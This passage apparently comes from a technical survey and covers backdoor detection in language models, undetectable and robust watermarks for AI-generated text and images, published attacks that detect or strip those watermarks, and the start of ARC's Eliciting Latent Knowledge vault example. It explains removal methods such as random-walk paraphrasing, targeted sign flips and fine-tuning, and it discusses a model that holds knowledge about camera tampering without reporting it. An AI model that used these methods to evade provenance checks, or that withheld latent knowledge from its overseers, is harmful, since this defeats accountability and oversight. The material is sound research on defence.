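Researchers working with trained networks have had more success, though without proofs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a test that measures how well a set of trusted data accounts for a model's behaviour on a given input, and flags the input if the fit is poor. On backdoored language models, it ranked a random trigger as more suspect than a random ordinary input at least 98% of the time, even where obfuscation had defeated detectors that use the model's internal activations. This is a strong result against the attacks in the experiments, but in the formal game the attacker knows the detection method and can design a backdoor to evade it.

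### The open question about shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues ask whether circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas. No efficient algorithm can learn them if cube roots modulo a large composite number are hard to compute, so a positive answer would provide the first natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The answer would be negative if the circuits in the obfuscation attack could be made shallow enough.

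The question still seems to be open. Christiano and colleagues left it unchanged in the conference version of their paper, and *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists finding a natural class of this kind as a central challenge. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) also covers shallow circuits, but its certifier has only examples. Adding a trigger that depends on t bits takes at most 2t + 2 extra gates and, in all but the shallowest circuits, one extra layer. A 20-bit trigger therefore needs at most 42 extra gates, and a uniformly random example would set it off with a probability of about one in a million. The defender in the game also has the circuit and the suspect input, so the hardness result for the certifier doesn't apply to the defender.

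## Undetectable watermarks for generated text and images

A watermark is a pattern in a model's outputs that only someone with a secret key can find. Like a backdoor, it is planted by the model's maker and hidden from users, but its purpose is to let people recognise generated text or images. With a watermark, a teacher could ask a provider whether an essay came from its model, instead of relying on software that looks for typical features of machine writing. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) point out in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that such software becomes less reliable as models write more like people, that people can evade it by paraphrasing, and that false accusations are more common for non-native writers of English.

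An earlier watermark by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues made the model more likely to choose words from one half of its vocabulary, and the detector counted how many words came from that half. This changes the model's writing in a way that users can notice. Providers are unlikely to make a good model worse on purpose, so Christ and colleagues looked for a watermark that nobody without the key could notice.

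### Three requirements

A watermarking scheme draws a key, uses it to produce marked answers to prompts, and later uses it to decide whether a text carries the mark. The detector sees the text but not the prompt. The scheme should meet three requirements:

- Undetectability: an observer can send prompts to the original model and to a second model, which is either the original again or the marked version. The observer may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers, then guesses what the second model is. No efficient observer has more than negligible advantage.
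- Soundness: for any text chosen independently of the key, the detector flags it with negligible probability.
- Robustness: if someone edits a marked output in a permitted way, for example by changing up to 10% of it, the detector still flags it, except with negligible probability. This applies only to outputs whose generation involved enough randomness.

Undetectability also guarantees quality. If the marked model wrote worse code or duller stories in any way that an efficient program could measure, that program could distinguish it from the unmarked model. Soundness protects a student who writes her own essay from being falsely flagged, since her words don't depend on the key. It does not rule out forgery by someone who has studied marked texts.

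An observer with unlimited time can always detect a useful watermark by trying every key on a moderate number of outputs. Watermarks therefore can't have the statistical undetectability that Bogdanov and colleagues proved for backdoors, unless the observer sees only a few outputs.

### Steering the model's random choices

A language model writes one token at a time. Christ and colleagues treat each token as a string of bits, so each token in GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 needs 17 bits. For each bit, the model supplies a probability p that the bit is 1. The program normally draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most p. To add a watermark, it instead takes each u from a sequence that the detector can reconstruct with the key. To a reader without the key, each bit still appears to be 1 with probability p.

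The detector can't compute p without the prompt, but it has u. It scores a bit ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. Unrelated text averages 1 per bit. In marked text, a 1 tends to occur when u is small, which raises the average to 1 + 0.69H, where H is the entropy of the choice in bits. The average is 1.69 for an even choice between 0 and 1, which has one bit of entropy, and 1.33 for a choice that is 90% certain. A fully certain choice averages 1, the same as unrelated text, so it gives the detector no evidence.

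If the program used the same sequence for every response, a user who asked the same question twice would get identical answers. The sequence must be new each time, but the detector has to recover it from the text alone. Christ and colleagues let the model write its opening with ordinary randomness until the opening is very unlikely to recur. They then feed the opening and the key into a pseudorandom function, which supplies the remaining numbers. The detector tries every possible opening and checks whether the rest of the text scores unusually high. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. A modified version chooses a new seed at intervals, so the detector can also recognise a long enough excerpt.

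### Why the output needs entropy

If a model always answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?", its answer can't carry an undetectable watermark, because any other answer would be noticeable. Christ and colleagues measure how much room a response has for a watermark by its empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives exactly that response. A response that involved 200 choices between two equally likely words has an empirical entropy of 200 bits.

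They define this for each response because a model's average entropy can be misleading. Suppose a model stops immediately 99% of the time and otherwise writes a very long random string. Its average entropy is high, but 99% of its responses are empty and can't carry a mark.

They also prove that no undetectable and sound scheme can mark responses that have low empirical entropy. At most 1,024 responses to a prompt have an entropy of 10 bits or less, since each has a probability of at least 1/1,024. Soundness means that the original model rarely produces a response that the detector flags. If the marked model often produces flagged responses from this set of 1,024, it must produce some of them more often than the original model does. An observer can detect this difference by sending the prompt to both models many thousands of times and comparing how often each response appears. At 100 bits,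 the same test would need more than 2^100 prompts.

In their own scheme, the detector's threshold for a text of L bits is λ√L above the average score of unmarked text, where λ is the security parameter. The score of unmarked text has a standard deviation of √L, so λ = 128 puts the threshold 128 standard deviations above the average. If each bit of text carries 0.1 bits of entropy, an output needs about 3.4 million bits, or 200,000 tokens, to reach that threshold. A threshold of ten standard deviations would still make false alarms extremely rare and need only about 1,200 tokens. The asymptotic theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much text a detector needs in practice.

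### Pseudorandom codes

The 2023 scheme is fragile because changing one word of a seed changes every number that the pseudorandom function derives from it. Shorter seeds would survive more edits, but they would soon repeat, which would let an observer notice correlations. With 20-bit seeds, a scheme of this type tolerates only error rates well below 5%, and seeds begin to repeat after about 1,000 outputs.

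Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, replaced the seed with a codeword, a string of bits whose hidden structure survives errors. An ordinary error-correcting code also has such a structure, but anyone can see it. The structure of a pseudorandom code is visible only to someone with the key. Their main construction works as follows:

1. The provider draws a list of secret parity checks. Each check names a few random positions, and a string passes if it has an even number of ones there.
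2. The provider finds a set of base strings that pass every check. Any XOR of base strings passes too. The provider also draws a random string z.
3. For each output, the program XORs a random selection of base strings, flips each bit with a small probability, and XORs the result with z. This gives the codeword.
4. The detector XORs the suspect string with z and counts failed checks. With r checks in total, it reports a watermark if the share that fails is below 1/2 − r^(−1/4).

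Without z, a string of zeros would pass every check under every key, which would violate soundness.

With 10,000 checks on three positions each, the threshold is 40%. A check fails if an odd number of its three bits have flipped. If 10% of bits flip at random, exactly one of the three flips with probability 24.3% and all three flip with probability 0.1%, so about 24% of checks fail.

| String | Expected share of failed checks | Result |
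|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 50% | Not flagged |
| Codeword with 10% noise | 24% | Flagged |
| Codeword with 20% noise | 39% | Usually flagged, but only just below the threshold |
| Codeword with 25% noise | 44% | Watermark lost |

False alarms are practically impossible here. An unmarked string fails 5,000 checks on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and is flagged only if it fails fewer than 4,000.

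Increasing the number of positions per check, called the weight, hides the checks better but makes the detector less tolerant of noise. At weight 10, even 10% noise makes about 45% of checks fail, and the detector misses the watermark. At weight 3, a string of 10,000 bits allows only about 170 billion different checks, so an observer with enough outputs could test them all. Christ and Gunn therefore let the weight grow in proportion to the logarithm of the string's length.

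Undetectability relies on learning parity with noise, the problem from section 1 in which someone sees the parities of random subsets of secret bits, with some of those parities flipped. Here the secret bits specify which base strings are selected, and each bit of the codeword is one noisy parity. If the problem is hard and the base strings look random, codewords look random even to someone who knows all the base strings.

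Christ and Gunn justify that last condition in two ways. The first is to make the planted XOR assumption, which says that nobody can efficiently tell random strings from strings that all satisfy a hidden sparse check. The second is to use so few base strings that they are almost perfectly random, but then the secret is short and the construction needs a stronger assumption about learning parity with noise. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) presents alternatives, including a code that needs no unproved assumption if the observer has limited memory.

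Codewords look random even to someone who has the base strings and z, so the provider can publish both. Anyone can then add the watermark, but only someone with the checks can detect it.

### From codewords to text and images

To write a bit that should be 1 with probability p, the program reads the next bit of the codeword. If p is 0.3, it writes 1 with probability 0.6 when the codeword bit is 1, and always writes 0 when the codeword bit is 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so the overall probability of a 1 is still 0.3. The written bit differs from the codeword bit 20% of the time. If p is 0.02, they differ 48% of the time, so the written bit carries almost no information about the codeword.

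Low entropy therefore acts as noise. If the codeword already has 10% noise and writing the text adds 20%, the total is 26%, because some flips cancel. With 10,000 checks, the detector misses the mark at that noise level. With a million checks, the threshold rises to 46.8% and the detector finds the mark again, but the text must be about a hundred times longer.

Deletions need separate treatment because removing one word shifts all later bits, so the checks use the wrong positions. Christ and Gunn encode each codeword bit as the majority of a longer random block. A random block of 101 bits typically has about eight more of one value than of the other, so shifting its boundaries by a few bits usually leaves the majority unchanged.

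This helps against a trick in which a user asks the model to insert emojis at random places between words and then deletes them. But the proof assumes that generating the text introduces errors as random as coin tosses, which roughly requires the text to have high entropy and few repeated words.

Robustness is a problem if people use a watermark to blame a provider for harmful text, because someone could make a harmless marked answer offensive by changing a few words, and the mark would survive. To prevent this, Christ and Gunn embed a digital signature of the preceding text and add a public algorithm that recognises only passages the model wrote verbatim. The robust detector can still be used for cases such as plagiarism.

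Image models of the type used in Stable Diffusion turn a list of random Gaussian numbers into a picture. Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song watermarked such images by using a codeword to set the sign of each number. The detector approximately reverses the generation process to recover the signs.

### The first cryptanalysis

Christ and Gunn corrected their own work before anyone attacked the scheme in practice. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a known result made the planted XOR assumption false at their chosen parameters, so they changed the parameters. They also found a gap in their robustness proof. In a long response, the errors in one codeword could depend on earlier codewords, and therefore on the key. They fixed this by masking each codeword with a one-time pad. Neither correction changed the definitions of undetectability and robustness.

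*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) gave the first estimates of the scheme's concrete security. In some settings, an attacker could detect the text watermark with about 2^22 operations, which a laptop can perform in about a second. The image scheme offered less than 46 bits of security against detection.

They also examined an attack on robustness in which the attacker uses information about the codeword to make a few especially damaging changes. For text with codewords of up to 2^17 bits, security against this attack was at most 75 bits at any weight they considered. 128-bit security would require codewords longer than 2^24 bits, or about a million tokens each at 17 bits per token.

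These attacks start from the public base strings, which a provider could keep secret. Secrecy would not fully protect the image scheme at its usual weight of 3, because its codewords have 2^14 bits and an observer would have only about 2^39 possible checks to test against marked images. A scheme with a fixed weight also does not meet the asymptotic definition of undetectability, because the number of possible checks grows only polynomially with codeword length.

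Wang and colleagues recommend longer codewords and higher weights, and more noise in the image scheme. They also replaced the key-generation procedure, which often produced weak keys. For text, nearly all keys were weak at weights 3 and 4. The new procedure is slower but makes weak keys very unlikely. As with the attack on HAWK-256 in section 1, the result changed parameters and implementations but not the definition.

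The text scheme's problem was more basic, since it produced no usable watermark to attack at ordinary settings. Wang and colleagues implemented it on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, generating 1,024 tokens at a time. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common when raised above 1. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the scheme's own detector could not find the watermark. At 1.4 it found 60% of watermarks, but the text kept switching between languages, and at 1.6 and above the text was nearly unreadable.

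Wang and Shang (2025) present two watermarking schemes in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*. They tested the first, which is efficient and robust, on two language models. Their formal guarantee of undetectability applies only to the second, which is theoretical.

### Text with little entropy

For large vocabularies, earlier robust schemes needed many tokens with entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The model had to choose repeatedly among a substantial part of its vocabulary, which people writing about a definite subject rarely do. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) reduced the requirement to a single bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens. Their watermark survives random substitutions of just under half the tokens, under essentially the same assumption about learning parity with noise.

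No scheme could survive every change to up to half the tokens at this level of entropy. Suppose a model writes a long list in which each word is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing up to half the words, an attacker can turn the list into any of about half of all possible lists. If the detector flagged all of these, it would also flag about half of all lists that have nothing to do with the model.

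The theorem assumes that the replaced positions are random and that the attacker decides in advance what may replace each word, for instance a list of synonyms. This fits a program that swaps words at random better than a student who rewrites whole sentences. To handle deletions as well, Mazor and colleagues assume a "natural" prompt, meaning that the errors in the embedded codeword behave like independent coin tosses. They concede that this is rather unrealistic, since words in ordinary language depend on each other and vary in entropy. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it does not show that a 1,000-token answer at temperature 1.0 could carry the mark.

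### Attackers who can query the detector

Robustness, as defined so far, assumes that edits don't depend on the key. An attacker who can use the detector may break this assumption by changing a text a little at a time and watching when the detector's answer changes. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) considers a stronger requirement called adaptive robustness, under which a mark must survive permitted edits even if the attacker can query the detector and choose each query after seeing the previous answers. The stricter encryption game in section 1 similarly lets the adversary request decryptions. Substring robustness extends the basic definition by also allowing the attacker to crop the text.

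*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) showed that undetectability does not make an image watermark hard to remove. In the image scheme, the mark depends only on the signs of the numbers that make up the starting point, and numbers close to zero are easy to flip. To flip 20% of the signs with random noise, an attacker must add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.73 to every number. Flipping only the 20% of numbers closest to zero moves the starting point less than a fifth as far. In some settings, the paper's attack needed one-fifteenth as much distortion as random noise. The altered numbers still follow a Gaussian distribution, so the picture looks as good as before.

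Lee and colleagues responded by rotating the list of numbers with a secret matrix, so that an attacker can't tell which small changes will flip a sign. They proved that, with this rotation, an attacker who sees many marked images but can't query the detector does no better than one who adds random noise.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) changed the removal game by letting the attacker submit a batch of queries to the detector before receiving the image to attack. In practice, an attacker can do this by spreading the queries over many accounts. The secret rotation fails in this game because the attacker can work out the matrix from the detector's answers and then use it against every later image. The attack improved the definition of removal, since a scheme that satisfied the old definition fails the new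 one, but the definition of undetectability stayed the same.

Their replacement uses a fresh rotation for each image and hides the information needed to undo it with a long-term secret. They prove that any efficient attacker succeeds at most negligibly more often than someone adding random noise √2 times as large. For example, if random noise of size 14.2 almost never removes the mark, no efficient attacker limited to changes of size 10 has more than a very small chance of removing it. They also show that the factor √2 can't be lowered for their scheme. The theorem covers changes of limited size to the starting numbers, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who has another model redraw the picture. The scheme did withstand such attacks in their experiments.

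Lee and Chang chose this game because detectors are becoming public. Google already lets people query the detector for SynthID, its watermark for Gemini's outputs, and Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text watermarks. A deployed watermark with a public detector can't be undetectable to people who query that detector. It can still leave quality unchanged, because Christ and colleagues' argument about quality holds even if the provider publishes the key, as long as what counts as quality doesn't depend on the key.

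## Whether a watermark can be made unremovable

The removal games in the previous section limit how far an attacker may change a marked output. Lee and Chang, for example, allow only bounded changes to the numbers from which a model generates an image. A student who hands in a model's essay as her own faces no such limit. She can even change the essay's meaning, as long as the result earns the same grade.

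*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which survive a stated class of edits, from strong ones, which no efficient attacker can erase without significantly reducing quality. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge quality and can move from one good answer to another through small changes.

### The random-walk theorem

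A successful attack can be defined using a function Q that scores the quality of every answer to a prompt between 0 and 1. The attacker receives a prompt x and a marked answer y, and returns an answer y′. The attack succeeds if the detector doesn't flag y′ and Q(x, y′) is at least Q(x, y). If the detector wrongly flags a share p of unrelated texts, the attacker's best expected success rate is 1 − p.

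The theorem gives the attacker two abilities:

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can compute Q, at least up to the quality of the model's own answers.
- **Making small random changes.** Each change keeps the quality with at least some fixed probability. Repeated changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through worse ones, and they don't lock the attacker into a regular cycle.

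The attacker makes random changes one at a time and undoes any that lower the quality. Suppose an answer has 100 places, and two equally good words fit each of them. At every step the attacker picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose its word. After 1,000 steps, the chance that some place is still untouched is below 0.5%. Once every place has been picked, the coin tosses have determined every word, so the text is a random one of 2^100 possibilities, independent of the watermark key. Soundness, the low false-alarm rate that protects honest students, requires the detector to leave nearly all such texts unflagged, so the attack almost always works.

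The general proof works the same way. A long enough walk approaches a fixed distribution of answers, which depends on the changes and the quality scores but not on the key. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attacker succeeds with probability about (1 − p)/2, where p is the false-alarm rate, using a number of changes proportional to the mixing time divided by the chance that a change preserves quality. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. The factor of 1/2 arises because they assume that good answers are connected, but only for quality levels from the median upwards. If good answers are also connected at lower levels, the success rate approaches 1 − p.

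The theorem does not bound the mixing time. If the walk needs more steps than anyone could take, the attack exists on paper only.

Some prompts have only one good answer, so an attacker cannot remove a watermark by changing the text into another good answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer cannot carry a watermark in the first place. They also expect attacks to become easier over time, since a model that can write good answers can probably recognise them too.

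In tests on three text watermarks, the attack lowered the average scores of marked texts from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above those of unmarked texts to between 0.7 and 1.6. For texts from which the attack had removed the mark, GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better than the altered versions, by 0.07 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Tests of the assumptions

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real attackers have these abilities. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote 270 marked texts using three watermarks. One was the watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and the other two, SIR and Adaptive, are designed to survive paraphrasing by taking the text's meaning into account. The researchers then ran random walks of 100 to 1,000 steps with seven kinds of change, from replacing single words to rewriting whole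 documents.

Nobody can compute the mixing time directly, because there are too many possible texts. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead took two answers to the same prompt, started a walk from one, and asked a language model which answer the resulting text came from. If the walk had fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. In 4,555 tests, Llama identified the origin 98.8% of the time, and two stronger models correctly resolved the remaining 53 cases. The walks were far from fully mixed, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

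However, an attacker doesn't need the random walk to mix fully. Rewriting a story can remove the word choices that carried the watermark while leaving the plot that reveals its origin. The removal rates are therefore better evidence of how secure the watermarks are than whether the walk fully mixes.

To test the automated judges, people compared 795 altered texts with the originals. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task, scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections. About a quarter of the texts it approved were worse than the originals, and such errors accumulate over a long walk. The watermarked model itself, which Zhang and colleagues had suggested using as the judge, scored between 67% and 71%, depending on its instructions.

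On average, the walks removed the mark from 26.1% of texts. Human reviewers found that about 60% of the successful attacks had made the text worse, which reduces the rate to 10.5%. But this average includes kinds of change that almost never worked, and an attacker would pick the most effective one. With the best choice for each watermark, the rate after human review was 18% for Adaptive, 23% for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark and 49% for SIR. These figures are rough because reviewers saw at most 20 texts for each combination. They also depend on the judges available in early 2025, and Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attack viable.

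Better judges would not help an attacker if small changes cannot turn one good answer into another without producing bad ones along the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a prompt that asks for a story, where *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would both be excellent answers. Changing one into the other in small steps would almost certainly produce incoherent mixtures of the two. Larger changes might avoid this, but an attacker with a tool that can rewrite a story so well could probably have it write the story in the first place.

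*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the quality judge cannot exist for computer programs, because a good answer to a programming prompt has to do what the prompt asks, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. This rules out only a perfect judge. An attacker could use one that is usually right about the programs in the walk, and ordinary software tests might be enough for that.

These objections limited where the theorem applies by showing that its assumptions fail for the attackers people had built so far. They did not change the definition of a strong watermark or produce a watermark that meets it.

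### A limit from coding theory

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves an impossibility result that needs no quality judge. The proof reduces a watermark to a code with a secret key. An encoder produces codewords, which are strings of symbols from an alphabet of size q, and a decoder labels any string as valid, tampered or invalid, where "invalid" means unrelated to the key. Soundness requires that any string fixed in advance be invalid under almost every key. Tamper detection requires the decoder to label altered codewords as tampered. Any sound and robust watermark for outputs of a fixed length gives such a code. For a fixed prompt, the marked answers are the codewords, and the decoder answers "tampered" whenever the watermark detector finds the mark.

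Suppose an attacker replaces every symbol with a fresh random one from an alphabet of size q. About 1/q of the symbols stay the same by chance, so about 1 − 1/q of them change, and the result is a completely random string. Soundness requires the decoder to call this string invalid, but tamper detection requires the decoder to call it tampered. No decoder can do both, so no watermark of this kind survives independent changes to more than a share 1 − 1/q of its symbols, which is one half for bits.

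Allowing more false alarms barely helps. A detector that may flag half of all random strings still misses about half of the altered codewords. Francati and colleagues also construct a code that works at every rate of alteration below the limit, so the limit is exact. The pseudorandom codes of the previous section already reach it for independent bit changes.

The proof uses only the number of changed symbols and the decoder's answers. It doesn't depend on what a codeword looks like to someone without the key, so the same limit applies whether or not the watermark is detectable.

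How much the limit matters depends on what counts as a symbol. If the symbols are tokens from GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277, the limit is 99.999%. A text with that many random tokens is gibberish, so the theorem has almost no bearing on useful edits in this case.

The theorem matters more for images. Francati and colleagues tested the image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song. One routine edit left pictures looking the same but flipped about half of the signs that carry the mark, and the detector consistently missed it. The theorem rules out every detector only if the new signs are independent of the old ones, and a routine edit may leave some of the information in another form that a different detector could use. The theorem limits what any proof of robustness can establish, but it doesn't change the definition of robustness.

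### A definition for released weights

All the schemes so far add the mark while the model is generating an output. If a company publishes its model's weights, users run the model with their own software and can simply omit that step. The mark then has to be part of the weights. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, define what it means for such a mark to be unremovable:

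1. The challenger draws a secret key and an original model, which represents ideal quality.
2. The challenger adds the mark and gives the marked model to the attacker.
3. The attacker returns a model.
4. The attacker wins if the detector doesn't find the mark in the returned model and that model is within a stated distance of the original.

The mark is unremovable if every efficient attacker wins with at most negligible probability.

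An attacker who knows how to train an equally good model can simply use that instead of the marked one, so a watermark can be unremovable only against attackers who lack this knowledge. Christ and colleagues represent the lack of knowledge as uncertainty about the original model, before the watermark was added. They assume that, for an attacker who has seen the marked model, the original follows a normal distribution centered on the marked model.

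They cite the random-walk theorem as a reason to limit the attacker's knowledge, so here an attack did influence a definition. The change weakened the requirement to admit useful schemes that a stricter definition would exclude, as δ does in differential privacy.

### A mark in the last layer

Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A bias is a constant that the last layer adds to one token's score. To mark a model, Christ and colleagues add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation ε to each bias. The list of added numbers, Δ, is the key. Raising a token's bias by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 1.65 in every context.

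To check a suspect model, the detector subtracts the original biases from the suspect's and takes the inner product of the result with Δ. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and ε is 0.5, the inner product is about 12,500 for the marked model. For a model with unrelated additions of the same size, it is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 56.

An attacker who knew Δ could subtract it. Its length is about 112, but an attacker without the key doesn't know its direction. In 50,000 dimensions, a guessed direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, so the attacker typically makes less than half a per cent of the intended progress. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark takes a change nearly √n times as large as adding it, where n is the size of the vocabulary. In the example, this ratio is about 70, ignoring constants. Removing the mark therefore leaves the attacker's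 model far from the original, which counts as poor quality in this game.

The detector can also work from text alone, by adding up the entries of Δ for each distinct token in the text. Unrelated text gives a total near zero. The marked model favours tokens with positive entries, so the total for its text grows with the number of distinct tokens. The proof for text is weaker than the proof for weights. It covers only attackers who change only the biases, and it assumes that, at enough steps, the plausible next tokens are about equally likely.

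Christ and colleagues tested the mark on two versions of the OPT language model, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, using responses of about 300 tokens. On the smaller model, the detector found at least 80% of marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more. They then attacked the larger model by adding further random noise to its biases. With noise the same size as the mark, the detector still found more than 80% of responses when ε was at least 0.6. When ε was 1 and the noise was twice the size of the mark, it still found at least half, but the quality score of the responses fell to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

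At these sizes the proof gives little assurance. It bounds the chance of missing a marked text by e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of different tokens. With ε = 0.3 and 100 different tokens, the detector could miss up to 44% of marked texts, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 different tokens.

The noise attack is also what an attacker with no information would try, so the tests support the geometry of the proof but not its assumption about what the attacker knows. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) makes a more general point about a related kind of mark, which identifies a stolen network by its answers to secret inputs. The mark is removable if some network performs as well as the marked one on all ordinary inputs but gets the secret ones wrong. A program that compares two networks on every ordinary input can show that one attempt at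 removal failed, but not that every other attempt would.

Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, object that Christ and colleagues' assumptions about text are strong and hard to verify. Their own scheme relies on a hard computational problem instead of the attacker's uncertainty. Each time the model generates a token, the scheme adds a fresh list of Gaussian numbers to the scores, with the numbers for k secretly chosen vocabulary tokens shifted slightly up or down. Under a variant of the planted clique assumption from section 1, an efficient algorithm needs about k² of these lists to detect the shift. A text of 1,000 tokens provides only 1,000 lists, which is too few if k is somewhat above 32, ignoring logarithmic factors.

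This gives a cleaner assumption, but it proves less than "unremovable" suggests. The theorem shows only that an efficient attacker can't find a Gaussian distribution close to that of the marked scores, and there may be other ways to remove the mark. Fixed biases also can't store a list that changes at every token, so the list has to be added during generation, which users of a published model control. Abdalla and Vershynin report no experiments.

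### Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer. A developer would have to add them, so an attacker would know that the original biases were all zero. The proof requires the attacker to be uncertain about the original biases, so the theorem, though correct, doesn't apply to these models.

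Most people who modify a published model have no interest in its watermark. They fine-tune it on their own data, merge its weights with another model's, or quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark durable if it survives such changes. They marked a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, modified it, and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens for each test. Besides the bias mark, they tested GaussMark, which adds noise to weights inside the network, and a distilled mark, which a model acquires by learning to imitate another model that uses Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark. The table gives the share of marked passages detected when the detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked ones.

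| Change to the model | Bias mark | GaussMark | Distilled mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (GPTQ method) | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Merging with the unmarked model, halfway | 93% | 68% | 50% |
| Merging, nine-tenths of the way | 35% | 10% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 48% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 51% | 66% | 55% |

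Quantisation doesn't harm the mark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the mark. Merging with the unmarked model weakens the bias mark predictably. The mark keeps 71% of its strength halfway to the unmarked model and 16% nine-tenths of the way. In practice people would usually merge two descendants of the same marked model, so this test is harsher than ordinary use.

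After 500 steps of fine-tuning all the weights on web text, the detector missed more than half of the marked passages for each of the three marks, although the writing was hardly any worse by the usual automatic measure, perplexity. This is consistent with Christ and colleagues' theorem, because ordinary text contains information about how often each word should occur, which is the kind of knowledge their attacker lacks. Training on such text probably pushes the altered biases back towards natural values. When Gloaguen and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that takes less compute and leaves the biases alone, the detection rate was 94% after 500 steps, though it fell to 62% after 2,500.

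They also found that a mark fades fastest in the subject people fine-tune the model on. More training on marked text makes the mark somewhat more durable. They distilled a mark into the much smaller GPT-2 using 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, the detection rate was 91% instead of 66% when the fine-tuning was on mathematics, and 84% instead of 73% when it was on web text. That much training would be expensive for a large model.

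The tests added a new requirement, durability, which a mark can fail even if it is unremovable in Christ and colleagues' sense. But researchers assess durability by measuring detection rates after a list of common modifications. They don't define an adversary or prove a theorem, and they will have to extend the list as people find new ways to modify models.

### Newer schemes

Later schemes have improved on these results without solving the problem. *MarkTune* (2025) trains the model to carry GaussMark more strongly while staying close to high-quality text, and reports good resistance to several attacks on the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tests a mark against fine-tuning on mathematics. On the more favourable of its two detection measures, the mark scored 0.70 after 300 steps and 0.37 after 1,500, compared with at most 0.48 and 0.23 for earlier methods. Even with this improvement, the mark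 disappeared from most texts after 1,500 steps.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) criticises the bias mark for favouring the same tokens in every context, which lets outsiders with enough text work out the list. Its own mark changes the matrix that turns the network's internal state into token scores. Every language model of this type has such a matrix, so there is no extra layer to switch off. The favoured tokens depend on the context, and contexts with similar meanings favour similar tokens, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. On unmodified models, the detector finds at least 99% of marked texts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The mark also resists fine-tuning better than earlier ones.

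These gains come with weaker soundness. The detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original, and its typical result for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. Bakshi and colleagues therefore can't state one false-alarm rate that holds for all unmarked text, whereas the definitions in the previous section require a bound for every text chosen independently of the key. The developer must also keep the original matrix secret, since anyone who has it can subtract it from the published one and recover the mark, so the method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

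## Eliciting latent knowledge and the builder–breaker game

People hide backdoors and watermarks in models on purpose, but a model can also contain latent knowledge that nobody hid. Latent knowledge is information that the model uses internally but does not report. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to train a model to reveal such information. The report approaches the problem through a game that resembles a security game but has no formal rules.

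### The vault and its two reporters

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the machinery, and the owner can watch a camera but can't follow what the machinery does. The system works in three steps:

1. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow.
2. A model trained on human ratings scores how good the predicted video looks.
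3. A search tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video still appears to show the diamond in place, so the sequence scores well. The predictor could hardly have produced that video without modeling the blocked camera, so its internal state should contain information about the tampering.

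To extract this information, the developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in cases people can't follow.

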